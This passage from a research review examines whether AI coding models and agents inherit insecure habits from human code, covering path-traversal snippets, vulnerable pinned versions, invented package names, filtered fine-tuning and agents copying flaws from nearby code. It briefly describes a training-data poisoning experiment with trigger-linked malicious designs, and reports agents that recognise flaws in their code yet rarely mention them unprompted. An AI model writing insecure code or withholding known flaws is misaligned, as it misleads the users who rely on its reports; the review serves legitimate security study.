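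It is much less clear how many developers look at this evidence. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public repositories that had turned on an optional setting to reject releases with weaker evidence than earlier ones, but there is no total from which to calculate a share. Eighteen interviews are also too few to estimate a rate.

### The economic case for not checking

Skipping these checks may be a sensible use of time. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, made this argument about ordinary computer users who ignore advice on passwords, suspicious web addresses and certificate warnings. Everyone who follows such advice pays for it in time, while only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. Suppose an attack costs each victim H hours, and the advice lowers a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp. The advice is then worthwhile only if

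hours spent following it each year < Δp × H

If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, the average loss is six minutes per user a year, so advice that takes more than about one second a day to follow takes more time than it can save. Herley put the yearly rate for phishing (fake messages and sites that steal passwords) at 0.37%. If clean-up takes ten hours, the average loss is 2.2 minutes a year, while inspecting web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes. Herley accepts that much security advice reduces risk, but argues that experts overrate it because they think of the worst case and give users' time no value.

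Five of the Rust developers in the survey by Hamer and colleagues likewise reasoned that malicious or vulnerable code was too rare to justify the effort of review. If, hypothetically, one package installation in 100,000 is malicious and cleaning up takes 100 hours, the expected loss is 3.6 seconds per installation. That justifies a glance at the spelling of the package's name, but not reading its source, let alone the source of 79 further packages.

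Developers have less reason to ignore known flaws on the grounds that they are rare. Peruma and colleagues cite an analysis of over 50 million npm dependency trees in which 25% of library versions had vulnerabilities. Many of these may be impossible to exploit in a given program, but checking a version for known vulnerabilities takes little time, and tools can do it automatically.

The larger difficulty is that skipping the check often harms someone else. Herley's users risked mainly their own time, because banks generally refunded stolen money. Developers, however, pass their mistakes on to everyone who runs their software. Peruma and colleagues recount that in September 2025 an attacker phished one npm maintainer and used the account to add malicious code to 18 popular libraries, which then hijacked cryptocurrency wallets. Counting only the maintainer's clean-up time would leave out nearly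 all of the damage. Saccone warned that one malicious npm package could spread itself through most of the registry, because each infected developer may publish packages too.

In the invented example, if the malicious package also took an hour from each of 1,000 users, the expected loss would rise from 3.6 seconds per installation to about 40 seconds. Herley's formula still applies if it counts the harm to everyone. A developer who has to do the checking but bears little of the harm will tend to check too little, even if they judge the risk correctly. Herley's argument therefore explains well why developers skip checks, but it does little to justify skipping them when other people will run the code.

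Coding agents have less reason than human developers to skip looking up a registry entry, because an agent can do it in seconds without taking up anyone's attention. An agent that learned from developers to skip the lookup would have inherited a habit that made more sense for them.

### Accepting AI-written code unread

Developers now also get unvetted code from AI assistants. *Insecure by design?*, a January 2026 briefing paper by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, describes this as a continuation of copying from Stack Overflow. They think the risk is greater because an assistant fits its answer to the user's own program, so the code usually works straight away and looks finished. A generated snippet also has no earlier readers who could have added a warning.

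To illustrate the risk of running unread code, one paper uses a file-upload function that ChatGPT wrote with GPT-4o. The function works, but a visitor can use it to overwrite other files on the server or upload a malicious program. A developer who tests it by uploading a photograph will find nothing wrong.

Glas and colleagues collected no new data on how often developers accept such code without reading it. They rely on earlier studies. For example, they cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues, first released in 2022, for the finding that developers often assume the assistant "knows better" and trust its output too much. The assistants of that time were far weaker than today's. Better code would justify some of that trust, but it would also give developers less reason to keep reading the code.

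Glas and colleagues cite interviews by Klemmer and colleagues (2024) in which experienced developers were confident that they could catch an assistant's mistakes. According to the briefing paper, their performance did not match this confidence. Interviews are good evidence of how confident developers are, but researchers would have to give them flawed code to review to measure their performance reliably. The paper also suggests that novices skip security checks mostly because they do not know what to look for, in which case telling them to read the code more carefully would achieve little.

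Accepting generated code can also mean accepting the packages it uses. Glas and colleagues note that assistants sometimes recommend outdated or vulnerable libraries, or packages that do not exist. An attacker who learns which package names an assistant tends to invent can register one of them. A developer who copies the suggested installation command will then install the attacker's package without misspelling anything.

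## Comparisons of model output with human code

If models learned insecure habits from developers, their code should contain the same mistakes as developers' code. Researchers have tested this mostly by looking for flaws in code, because they can compare a model's program directly with a person's. There is less evidence on conduct, and it concerns which packages and versions models choose.

### One flaw from a 2010 snippet to chatbots

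The best-documented case is a short program that sends files from a folder to anyone who requests them over the web. It runs on Node.js, which executes JavaScript outside the browser, and its central line builds the path of the file to send:

`const filename = path.join(process.cwd(), uri);`

Here `process.cwd()` is the folder the program runs in, and `uri` is the path the visitor requested. In a file path, `..` means "go up one folder", and `join` applies this when it combines the two parts. If the program runs in `/home/myapp/` and a visitor requests `../../etc/passwd`, the result is `/etc/passwd`, a system file outside the folder. This flaw, known as path traversal (CWE-22), lets an attacker read any file the program can read.

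A developer who tries the attack in a browser will probably conclude that the program is safe. Browsers simplify an address before sending it, so a request for `http://localhost/../../etc/passwd` reaches the server as a request for `/etc/passwd`, and the server looks for that path inside its own folder. The command-line tool curl does the same unless the user adds `--path-as-is`. Attackers can write requests that keep the dots.

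*Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld et al., 2025) traces the code to a 2010 gist, a snippet shared through GitHub. Commenters warned about the flaw in 2012, 2014 and 2018, but others insisted the code was safe, one of them after testing it. The snippet spread to Mozilla's developer documentation, which Mozilla corrected in 2022, to a Stack Overflow page with over 758,000 views, and to several programming courses. To count surviving copies, the researchers searched GitHub for likely programs, ran those flagged by static analysis, and placed a marker file outside the folder each program was supposed to serve. Of the 4,489 programs they could run automatically, 1,756 returned the marker file.

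According to the paper, owners fixed only 63 of the 464 projects that received full reports. Leiden University's *Vulnerability in open-source code has been floating around for 15 years* (2025) gives the number of patched projects as around 1,600, but that figure counts patches the researchers generated and tested themselves.

The team then asked chatbots to write a file server of this kind without third-party libraries, ten times for each chatbot or chatbot mode. They attacked all 80 programs and found 76 vulnerable. When they asked for a secure version in the same conversation, 42 of the 80 revised programs were still vulnerable. When they instead asked for a secure server at the start of a new conversation, 56 of the 80 programs were vulnerable.

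The paper's text names only GPT-3.5 and three modes of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Cyber Security News' *New Study Uncovers Vulnerable Code Pattern Exposes GitHub Projects To Path Traversal* adds GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. These are old versions, so their rates are weak evidence about current models. A newer study by Blain and Noiseux tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but its measure is broader. Its prompts on handling input covered database queries and shell commands as well as file paths, and 56% of the resulting programs were vulnerable.

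Jafar Akhoundali, who found the snippet, explains the chatbots' behaviour as "garbage in, garbage out". This is plausible, since the snippet was widespread in the sources models are trained on. The pages that spread it also carried correct warnings, so the chatbots had probably trained on both, but their first answers followed the code. However, the vulnerable program is close to the shortest one that does what the prompt asks. Without third-party libraries, the chatbots had to handle the file path themselves, and a programmer who had never seen the snippet could easily make the same mistake. The experiment did not include a model trained without the snippet, so it could not show whether the chatbots were recalling the code or had arrived at it independently.

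### Giving models and people the same task

Security benchmark studies typically analyse generated code without a matched human baseline, according to *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), which compares human and AI code in Python, Java and C. Two older studies did include one, but both tested tools that are now obsolete.

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, tested GitHub's code-completion tool, Copilot, on 152 cases from a catalogue of real flaws in C and C++ projects. They identified the faulty lines from the change that had fixed each flaw, deleted those lines and everything after them, and let Copilot continue the file. Copilot reproduced the developer's flaw in about 33% of cases and the later fix in about 25%. In the rest, its code matched neither.

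The paper concludes that Copilot was not as bad as human developers, but the study's design cannot support a general ranking. It included only cases in which a developer had introduced a flaw, so the human failure rate was 100% by selection, and any tool that sometimes avoided the flaw would have looked better. A fair comparison would also include cases in which developers had written safe code, to measure how often Copilot introduced a flaw there.

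The 33% is also ambiguous as evidence of inheritance. The projects were public, so Copilot's training data may have included the flawed file itself, and the tool could have been recalling that file rather than following a habit common to many programmers. Copilot was also more likely to repeat older flaws and to produce the fix for recent ones. This may be because older flawed code had more time to spread, but older flaws may also have been of different kinds.

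In *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023) repeated the Python part of an earlier test with a newer version of Copilot. The share of vulnerable suggestions fell from about 36% to about 27%. In one path-traversal task, all seven of the original suggestions were vulnerable, but none of the six newer ones were. In a task that involved loading untrusted data, vulnerable suggestions rose from 5 of 19 to 17 of 22. The counts for each task are small, and the two studies removed duplicates differently. Still, if a model simply reproduced the proportions of safe and unsafe code in public repositories, its rates should not change this much between versions. GitHub's changes to the tool probably also affected the results.

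*Just another copy and paste?* (Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams, 2024) compared GPT-3.5's code with the Java answers from Stack Overflow that Chen and colleagues had labelled as secure or insecure. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the original questions. Most of the human snippets would not compile on their own, which left 108 pairs. CodeQL, a static analysis tool, found 302 flaws in the human snippets and 248 in GPT-3.5's. Almost the same number of snippets had at least one flaw, with 83 from people and 87 from GPT-3.5.

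| Type of flaw | GPT-3.5 | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or broken cryptography | 95 | 122 |
| Files or connections not closed properly | 37 | 29 |
| Passwords or keys written into the code | 36 | 20 |
| Random-number generator seeded incorrectly | 0 | 16 |
| Loop that never ends | 8 | 0 |

The three most common types of flaw came in the same order in both sources. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because all the questions were about Java security and misused cryptography was likely to top both lists whoever answered. The resemblance between individual flaws was weak, with only about a quarter of the 274 distinct flaws that CodeQL found appearing in both sources.

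The same questions tended to draw flawed code from both people and the chatbot. Among pairs in which at least one snippet was flawed, both were flawed in 79%. About four fifths of the snippets from each source were flawed, so the figure would have been about 65% even if the person and the chatbot had erred independently. The excess need not come from training data. GPT-3.5 could have been imitating insecure code in the prompt, since it received the full text of each question and people who ask for help often paste in insecure code of their own, as Fischer and colleagues found in their study of Android apps.

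Later work at a larger scale found clearer differences between human and machine code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that the human code was more structurally complex and had more design and maintenance problems. The AI code was simpler and more repetitive, with unused elements, leftover debugging lines and more severe vulnerabilities. A model that reproduced the average programmer's work would not show this pattern. The habits could still be inherited if models learned disproportionately from tutorials, which also tend to be short and simple. That version of the hypothesis is harder to refute, but researchers could test it by checking whether AI code resembles tutorial code more closely than finished software.

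### Mistakes that many models share

Programmers have limited freedom in how they write working code, so two of them may write the same flawed line independently. Version numbers are better evidence of copying, because many programs will run with any of several releases of a library. If models keep specifying the same release, they probably learned it from their training data.

In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on PinTrace, a collection of 1,000 Python problems from Stack Overflow. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers asked each model to solve every problem and note each library's version in a comment beside the line that loads it. They then looked up each version in a database of known vulnerabilities.

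The models often chose the same version of a library. When they named a version of `requests`, a popular library for fetching web pages, it was 2.31.0 in 75% of cases, although the library has over 50 published versions. For Django REST framework, 73% of the named versions were 3.14.0, and for the numerical library NumPy, 43% were 1.24.3. Both `requests` 2.31.0 and Django REST framework 3.14.0 have known vulnerabilities, and at least nine of the ten models chose each of them.

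Depending on the model, between 37% and 56% of the solutions used at least one vulnerable version. These rates are hard to interpret for two reasons. PinTrace contains only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, which raises the rate. And when a model named no version, the study assigned the latest release available in February 2026 and counted its flaws. This probably explains the most frequent vulnerable entry, Django 6.0.1, which appears 400 times across all ten models. GPT-5.4 never named a version newer than its training data, which ended in August 2025, and Django 6.0.1 was released months later. Assigned versions do not affect the figures for `requests`, Django REST framework and NumPy, which count only versions that the models wrote.

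The models also tended to name old versions, with the median version released 9 to 31 months before a model's training data ended, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues suggest that older releases have had more time to accumulate mentions in documentation and in the files where projects list their dependencies. This is a good explanation, and counting how often developers' own files name each version would test it.

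If this explanation is right, the models did learn these choices from people, but not necessarily from careless people. A developer who wrote `requests==2.31.0` in mid-2023 was choosing the newest release, whose vulnerabilities became public only later. Copying that line in 2026 without checking the version is unsafe. The model would then have inherited the developer's text but not an insecure habit, and the fault would be using an old answer as if it were current.

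The models had probably seen warnings about many of these versions. For each model, between 72% and 91% of the vulnerabilities in the versions it chose were public before its training data ended. Yet an instruction to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities reduced the share of affected solutions by at most 2.2 percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the share rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. Putting a list of safer versions in the prompt reduced the share to between 11% and 28%. This suggests that the models could not reliably identify vulnerable versions from memory, though an agent with access to a vulnerability database could look them up instead.

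Blain and Noiseux found a shared mistake in C code, where programs have to reserve memory before using it. A program that needs room for `n` integers might call `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`. An integer usually takes four bytes, so for n = 2³⁰ + 1 the program needs 2³² + 4 bytes. But 32-bit arithmetic wraps round to zero at 2³², so the multiplication gives 4. The program reserves room for one integer and then writes more than a billion. Checking the size of `n` before multiplying prevents this, but none of the seven models did so consistently.

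Blain and Noiseux suspect that this omission comes from C code on the internet, and the uniform results across models from different companies fit that suspicion. But the multiplication in this example would not wrap on a 64-bit machine, so the models may have learned the omission from programmers who left out the check because they did not expect it to matter.

When five older models reviewed their own flawed code, they recognised 78.7% of the flaws overall, ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large. Like some of the students in the password-storage experiment, the models had knowledge that they did not use unprompted. But most of the students who were asked for secure storage attempted it, whereas telling the five models to follow good security practice lowered the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8% and made almost no difference to memory errors.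 The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but the models' failure seems to go beyond the human tendency to leave out whatever a request does not mention.

### Package names that do not exist

Models also share mistakes that people rarely publish. One is the invention of package names, which attackers can then register.

In a 2025 security conference paper, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models name software packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated their test on five leading models from 2026. The models produced 199,840 answers in Python and JavaScript, and the researchers looked up the packages in the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and all five models had 104 invented names in common. The rate is about the same as that of commercial models in 2024, so improvements in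 coding ability since then have not removed the problem.

Copying human code does not obviously explain why models refer to nonexistent packages. If models mainly reproduced human mistakes, they should favour mistakes that testing misses, like the flawed file server, which stayed in public code for 15 years because it works in ordinary use. A program that needs a nonexistent package stops with an error the first time anyone runs it, and the developer has to correct the name, so few such lines should reach the code that models train on.

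Some invented package names do have human origins. A Python package can have one name in the registry and another in code, so a developer installs `scikit-image` but writes `import skimage`. A person could mistakenly use the import name in an installation command, just as a model does. People made a similar mistake in Tschacher's experiment when they tried to install `urllib2`, which is already part of Python. In an earlier version of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 26 of the names on the shared list were correct import names of this kind.

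*Names Can Hurt* (2026) found both sorts of name in the output of smaller models that run on a user's own computer. A classifier checked 823 package mentions and flagged 179 as invented. About half of these did exist on PyPI, but their entries looked suspicious. They included `skimage` and `pil`, which resemble the names that programmers use in code for `scikit-image` and `Pillow`. The other half, including `embedflow`, `vectorcache` and `pyyamlplus`, matched no package. These look like combinations of common parts of real names.

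The models in the PinTrace study invented version numbers in the same way, and about 11% of the versions they wrote matched no published release. Several models asked for version 4.8.0 of `opencv-python`, an image-processing package, although its real releases have a fourth number, as in 4.8.0.74. Six models named NumPy 2.2.5, which was released after their training data ended. Some of those end dates are uncertain because the researchers got them by asking the models, so some models may have seen the release in training. Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the models extended the sequence of earlier versions.

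When ten models from different companies make the same mistake, this suggests a common cause, but not necessarily a human mistake that they all learned. Models also agree on names that probably no developer ever used. They may have learned the same naming conventions and made the same guess from them, or text that one model generated may have entered another's training data.

However, inventing a package name and failing to check it are separate errors. Inventing a name is probably not a human habit, but failing to check one could be, since many developers install packages without opening the registry page. Still, a developer who had only a vague idea of a package's name would normally search for it. The models in these tests only had to write an answer, so the rate of invented names does not show whether an agent that can query the registry does so before installing a package.

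The danger to users also depends on whether attackers register the invented names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* reports that about 1% of them were registered within six months. The researchers had accidentally left their list of names public during that time, but the published names were no more likely than the others to be registered. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries had since removed, and an attacker published malware under another after the tests.

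### Other routes to the same flaw

How much a resemblance between human and model code supports inheritance depends on how likely it would have been anyway. If R is the resemblance and I is the hypothesis that the model learned the flaw from human examples, the strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(R | I) / P(R | not I)

An insecure pattern in a model's output is evidence of inheritance if it is much more likely to appear when the model has learned it from human code than when it has not. If it is about equally likely in both cases, it is little evidence either way. A model that had learned the file server snippet would probably reproduce it, but a model that had not might well leave out the path check too, because the program is shorter without it and still passes every ordinary test. A model is much less likely to produce `requests` 2.31.0 without having learned it, because fetching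 a web page doesn't require that version. The version numbers are therefore better evidence that models repeat what people wrote, but weaker evidence that those people were careless.

Agents can also pick up insecure habits from the code already in a project. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents copied vulnerabilities from existing code and, when asked to explain them, often attributed them to that code. An agent working in a flawed project would therefore write code resembling that of the project's human authors even if its training data contained no insecure code.

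Differences between human and model code do not refute inheritance either. GPT-3.5 never seeded a random-number generator incorrectly in the comparison with Stack Overflow, but it might have learned that mistake in pretraining and lost it in post-training. Almost any single comparison can be reconciled with inheritance in this way, so such comparisons are a poor test of it. The resemblances fit inheritance, and those in version numbers fit it well, but they do not prove it. To prove it, researchers would have to change the human examples in a model's training data and see whether its mistakes changed with them.

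## Experiments that change the training data or the surrounding code

The most direct test of inheritance would train one model on ordinary code and another on the same code without the insecure examples, then give both the same tasks. Researchers have run versions of this experiment, but on already pretrained models, so they changed only the last part of what the model learned. Others have kept the model fixed and changed the surrounding code, which tests whether the model imitates what is in its context. Both kinds of experiment concern flaws in code, not what agents install or run.

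### Training without the insecure functions

In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) took 113,811 Python functions with short descriptions from a public collection of GitHub code. They ran each function through Bandit, a static analysis tool for Python, which flagged 6,965 (about 6%). The faults included using the broken hash function MD5, writing passwords into the code, and building database queries by joining strings. They fine-tuned two copies of CodeT5, a small pretrained code model, one on all the functions and the other on the 106,846 that Bandit had not flagged.

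The researchers compared the two copies by asking each for five functions that programmers often write insecurely. They made every request three times, but each copy's answer to a given request never changed, so the comparison rests on five distinct outputs per copy.

| Request | Trained on all functions | Trained on filtered functions |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt a string | No encryption | No encryption |
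| Check whether a user is in a database | Unsafe query, needs repair | Safer query, needs repair |
| Run a shell command | Runs no command | Runs no command |
| Evaluate an expression | Does not work | Does not work |
| Load data from a file | Judged correct and secure | Judged correct and secure |

The two copies of the model differed only on the database query. The copy trained on all the data inserted the username directly into the query. The other used a placeholder, as a parameterised query does, but kept repeating the same condition. Even with the query fixed, its function would have reported that any user exists, because it did not check the query's result.

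This is very little evidence, because if filtering had no effect and the two copies differed on one request by chance, the filtered copy would do better half the time. Xia and Alalfi also describe the support for their hypothesis as weak. Both copies started from the same pretrained CodeT5 model, so filtering could not undo anything the model had already learned from insecure queries.

Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, ran a similar experiment with almost 40 times as many functions. They checked 4.4 million Python functions with Semgrep, a static analysis tool, using 686 rules, 582 of them about security. Semgrep flagged 219,723 functions (about 5%) for problems of any kind and found syntax errors in another 37,253. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on all the functions, and another copy on only the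 functions that were in neither group. They then asked each copy to write the same 551,641 functions.

Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions from the copy trained on unfiltered data and 2.16% of those from the copy trained on filtered data. Filtering did not make the model noticeably less capable. The unfiltered copy solved 51% of the problems in HumanEval, a small programming test, and the filtered copy solved 50%.

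Most of the problems in this count were unrelated to security. Based on the published totals and percentages, the copy fine-tuned on ordinary code produced about 5,030 security problems, and the copy fine-tuned on filtered code produced about 2,760, or 45% fewer. The original model, before any fine-tuning, produced about 5,150 on the same requests. Fine-tuning on ordinary code therefore barely changed the number of security problems, while fine-tuning on filtered code nearly halved it.

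This is much better evidence that insecure examples in training data lead a model to write insecure code. However, the researchers used Semgrep both to filter the data and to score the results, so the second copy may have learned to avoid the patterns that Semgrep recognises while still writing flaws that Semgrep misses. The fine-tuning examples also came last in training and were the same kind of function that the researchers later requested, so they probably had more influence than they would have had in the middle of pretraining.

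The fine-tuning data doesn't explain all of the results. The second copy still wrote almost 12,000 flagged functions, although its fine-tuning data contained none. It must have learned those patterns in pretraining or produced them without an example to copy. Maintainability problems made up 65% of the problems in the first copy's output but about 20% of those in its training data. Two mistakes that were rare in the human code accounted for most of the increase: leaving the parentheses off a function call, and writing an `if` statement that does the same thing either way.

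### Training on repaired code

An earlier approach added secure examples instead of removing insecure ones. In *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2024) collected 4,900 fixes for known vulnerabilities in 580 C and C++ projects. They fine-tuned two models of about 7 billion parameters on the repaired code, then asked them to complete 52 programs designed to invite a dangerous mistake. For one of the models, CodeGen2, the share of secure completions rose from 56% to 62.4%.

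The improvement suggests that a few thousand human examples can slightly change how a model writes code. But Li and colleagues compared each model only with itself before fine-tuning, so they could not separate the effect of the repairs from that of additional training on C and C++. A better control would have been a copy of each model fine-tuned on the unrepaired versions of the same files.

An experiment with no code in its training data shows why such a control is needed. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases*, fine-tuned two models on 2,000 online comments. They report that fine-tuning on ordinary comments raised the rate of flagged code by 16% relative to the original models, and fine-tuning on toxic comments raised it by 34%. If that is right, fine-tuning can make a model's code less secure even when the new training data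 contains no insecure code.

However, the experiment's measure of security was poor because it combined warnings from Bandit with those from Pylint, a general code checker that produced most of the warnings. For one model, Llama 3.1, Bandit flagged 1.19% of the code before training, 1.20% after one pass through ordinary comments and 0.95% after one pass through toxic ones. The experiment shows why a control group is useful, but it is weak evidence that training on comments makes code less secure.

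### Pretraining experiments and data attribution

The claim that coding agents inherit insecure habits is mainly about pretraining, when models are trained on most of their human-written code. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers on training data and generated code. Ten of them linked vulnerable training examples to insecure output, but their evidence varied widely. One of the ten, an audit of a code corpus, found 19,944 files whose later versions fixed known vulnerabilities. This shows that models could have been trained on insecure code, but not that they learned from it.

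In another experiment, researchers planted malicious hardware designs in the training data, each linked to a trigger, and the model reproduced the malicious design when the trigger appeared in a request. Improta and colleagues describe an experiment in which increasing the proportion of vulnerable functions in a small fine-tuning set led to more vulnerabilities in the output. These experiments show that a model can learn a flaw from examples, but not how much of the insecure code from commercial models comes from ordinary mistakes in their training data.

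In the closest experiment to a proper pretraining test, summarised by He and colleagues, researchers removed programs that do not compile from the training data and kept the model's architecture, the amount of training text and the rest of the data the same. The resulting model wrote correct code more often. No one seems to have published an equivalent experiment that removes insecure code from the pretraining data and measures how secure the model's code is. Cost is probably one reason, since each comparison requires pretraining at least two models from scratch.

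Researchers can use data attribution to study an existing model without training another. One method, influence functions, estimates how much a model's behaviour would change if a training example counted for slightly more or less. In principle, a researcher could rank training examples by how much they contributed to an insecure line that the model wrote. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) applies the method to code generation, but to detect contaminated batches of prompts. Tracing insecure output to pretraining data would require access to that data, which the makers of commercial models rarely give.

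### Identical tasks beside secure or insecure code

Changing what a model reads while it works is much easier than changing its training data. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in projects that differed only in the security of their existing code. The agents were recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Claude Code or Codex.

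In one setting, agents had to write the server side of a web application, such as a task board or an invoice tool. The 96 tasks covered 24 applications, each in four programming frameworks. The project already contained up to five finished applications, which the new one did not depend on. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each of these neighbours. The insecure versions had flaws such as unsafe file paths and missing permission checks, but they passed the same functional tests. For comparison, the agents also did each task with no neighbours. The researchers tested every new application and then attacked it.

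The other setting used 20 pairs of tasks in five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. Each task centred on a place where the project had once had a memory-safety flaw, which let the program read or write outside the memory reserved for it. The researchers removed the code there and asked the agent to replace it, working from a description that did not mention the danger. The two tasks in each pair differed in whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safeguard. The researchers tested the agent's code by running the program on an input that had triggered the original flaw.

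Sun and colleagues scored both settings by the share of outputs that were correct and free of the tested flaws:

score = average of pass(y) × Π secᵥ(y)

Here pass(y) is 1 if output y works and 0 otherwise, and secᵥ(y) is 1 if the tests find no flaw of type v and 0 otherwise. These values are multiplied, so one failure of any kind reduces an output's score to 0. Web applications counted as working if they passed the functional tests, but C and C++ projects only had to still compile.

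The agents' average score on the web applications was 3.4 percentage points lower with insecure neighbouring code than with none, and 4.4 points higher with secure neighbouring code, a gap of 7.8 points between the two. The effect varied by model. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 9.0 points from secure neighbouring code, while GLM 5.3 gained only 1.4 and lost 4.5 when the neighbouring code was insecure.

In the C and C++ projects, the average gap was 35.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 91% beside secure code to 42% beside insecure code. In one task, from the smart-card software OpenSC, the agent read a neighbouring file that did almost the same job as the missing code. The agent's code checked that an identifier would fit in memory when that file did, but not when the researchers had removed the check from the file.

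Sun and colleagues think the second gap was larger because the agents had to read the surrounding code to complete the task, whereas they could ignore the neighbouring applications. This is plausible, but the settings also differed in language, type of flaw and method of testing. The researchers also chose the C and C++ tasks because similar code existed elsewhere in the project, so the 35.4-point gap shows how strongly agents can follow a similar example when there is one. The average effect in ordinary C projects may be much smaller. The gap also cannot be divided into harm from insecure code and help from secure code, because these tasks had no version without an example.

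The types of flaw the agents wrote also suggest that they were copying specific patterns. The neighbours' flaws had little consistent effect on the new application's security when those flaws could not occur in it. When the researchers made the neighbours insecure in only one way, the agents wrote other types of flaw about as often as before. If insecure code had led the model to imitate a generally careless programmer, those other flaws should have become more common too.

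### Instructions about the existing code

The researchers also added a sentence or two to the request. Telling the agents to follow the structure and style of the existing code increased the influence of both good and bad examples. GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbours doubled to 9.0 points, and in the C and C++ projects the gap widened for all five models tested, to between 39 and 55 points. Users often make this request because a project is easier to maintain when its parts look alike.

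Warning the agents not to bring in bugs from existing code had mixed results on the web applications. With the warning, Claude Opus 5 scored as well beside insecure code as it did with no neighbouring code, but the drop in GPT-5.6 Sol's score did not change. The warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code compared with asking the agents to follow the existing style. The agents seem to have relied less on existing code in general, without getting much better at telling which parts were safe to copy.

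A general reminder to follow security best practices substantially improved the web applications, even without neighbouring code. In the C and C++ projects, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 100% beside secure code and 68% beside insecure code. The agents could clearly write secure code more often than they did by default. Across the five models, either the reminder or the warning narrowed the gap between scores beside secure and insecure code, but 11 to 32 points remained, so nearby insecure code still affected the agents.

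### What the agents recognised and how they explained it

Sun and colleagues then questioned three of the agents about C and C++ code in which they had reproduced the flaw. In one copy of the conversation, they asked the agent to review its work for bugs. In another, they asked why it had written the code that way. The agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of the reviews, and in 76.5% of the explanations they said they had followed other code with a similar flaw.

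The first figure suggests that ignorance was not the main problem, although a request to look for bugs is a strong hint. As in Blain and Noiseux's test of recognition, the reviews covered only vulnerable code, so the false alarm rate is unknown. The agents rarely mentioned the flaw unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in the final message for 11.8% of its vulnerable outputs, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

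An agent's explanation of its own code is weaker evidence, because a model can give a plausible reason that had no effect on what it wrote. The explanations are credible here mainly because the experiment independently showed that the agents' code changed when the researchers changed the nearby code.

Memory of the original projects may also have affected the results, since their code was public and could have been in the training data. GLM 5.3 was the only model whose reasoning the researchers could read, and in 64% of its runs that reasoning included claims to remember the original code. Nobody checked whether those claims were accurate. But both tasks in each pair required the same missing code, so memory alone cannot explain why the agents did worse beside insecure examples.

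### A study that found no clear effect

Wu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in another experiment from the same December 2025 paper. They took 200 C and C++ functions with known vulnerabilities and showed six models either the vulnerable version or the patched one. They then asked the models to write a new function in the same programming style that solved a different problem in a different domain. A language model judged whether the new function had the same type of flaw as the original.

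On average, the new function had the flaw in 48.7% of cases after a vulnerable example and 45.4% after a patched one. All six models had a higher rate after the vulnerable example, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Wu and colleagues concluded that models do not readily learn vulnerabilities from single examples.

| | Web applications | C and C++ projects | Single functions |
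|---|---|---|---|
| Existing code | Up to five complete applications | Similar code in a real project | One function in the prompt |
| Task | Another application open to the same types of flaw | Missing code that does a similar job | A different function in a different domain |
| Test for flaws | Attacks on the running application | An input that triggered the original flaw | A language model's judgement |
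| Average gap | 7.8 points | 35.4 points | 3.3 points |

The most important difference is probably whether the flaw could carry over to the new task. A video-decoding function might lack a bounds check that a function in another domain would never need. The web application tests also found little effect in such cases. On this reading, the results are compatible, because a bad example matters mainly when the agent is writing code that needs the same safeguard.

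Wu and colleagues report similar results with all the other prompts they tried, which counts against this explanation. One of those prompts told the models to use exactly the same patterns and to copy the example's approach to checking input. The new functions still had to differ from the example, but a strong tendency to imitate should have shown up more clearly with that instruction.

The study could also have missed a real effect. With 200 functions in each group and a flaw in roughly half the outputs, a difference had to exceed about ten percentage points to be statistically significant for any one model. The 7.8-point gap from the web applications would not have been significant here.

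Errors by the judging model would have made a real difference look smaller. If the judge flags a proportion s of flawed functions and wrongly flags a proportion f of sound ones, then

measured gap = (s − f) × true gap

If the detector caught 70% of flaws and wrongly flagged 35% of sound functions, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 3.5. These rates are invented, but the same paper found that language models were not very good at detecting vulnerabilities.

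The paper's paired results are also hard to reconcile with its conclusion. On average, a model produced the flaw after the vulnerable example but not the patched one in 47.8 cases, and the reverse in 31.2. The researchers call this symmetrical, but these counts imply a difference of 8.3 points, not the 3.3 in their main results. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a large effect from one unrelated function than against imitation in general.

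The later study also used newer models, and its agents could explore a project and choose which files to read. No experiment has tested these two changes separately, so it is unclear how much each mattered.

### Imitation and the origin of a habit

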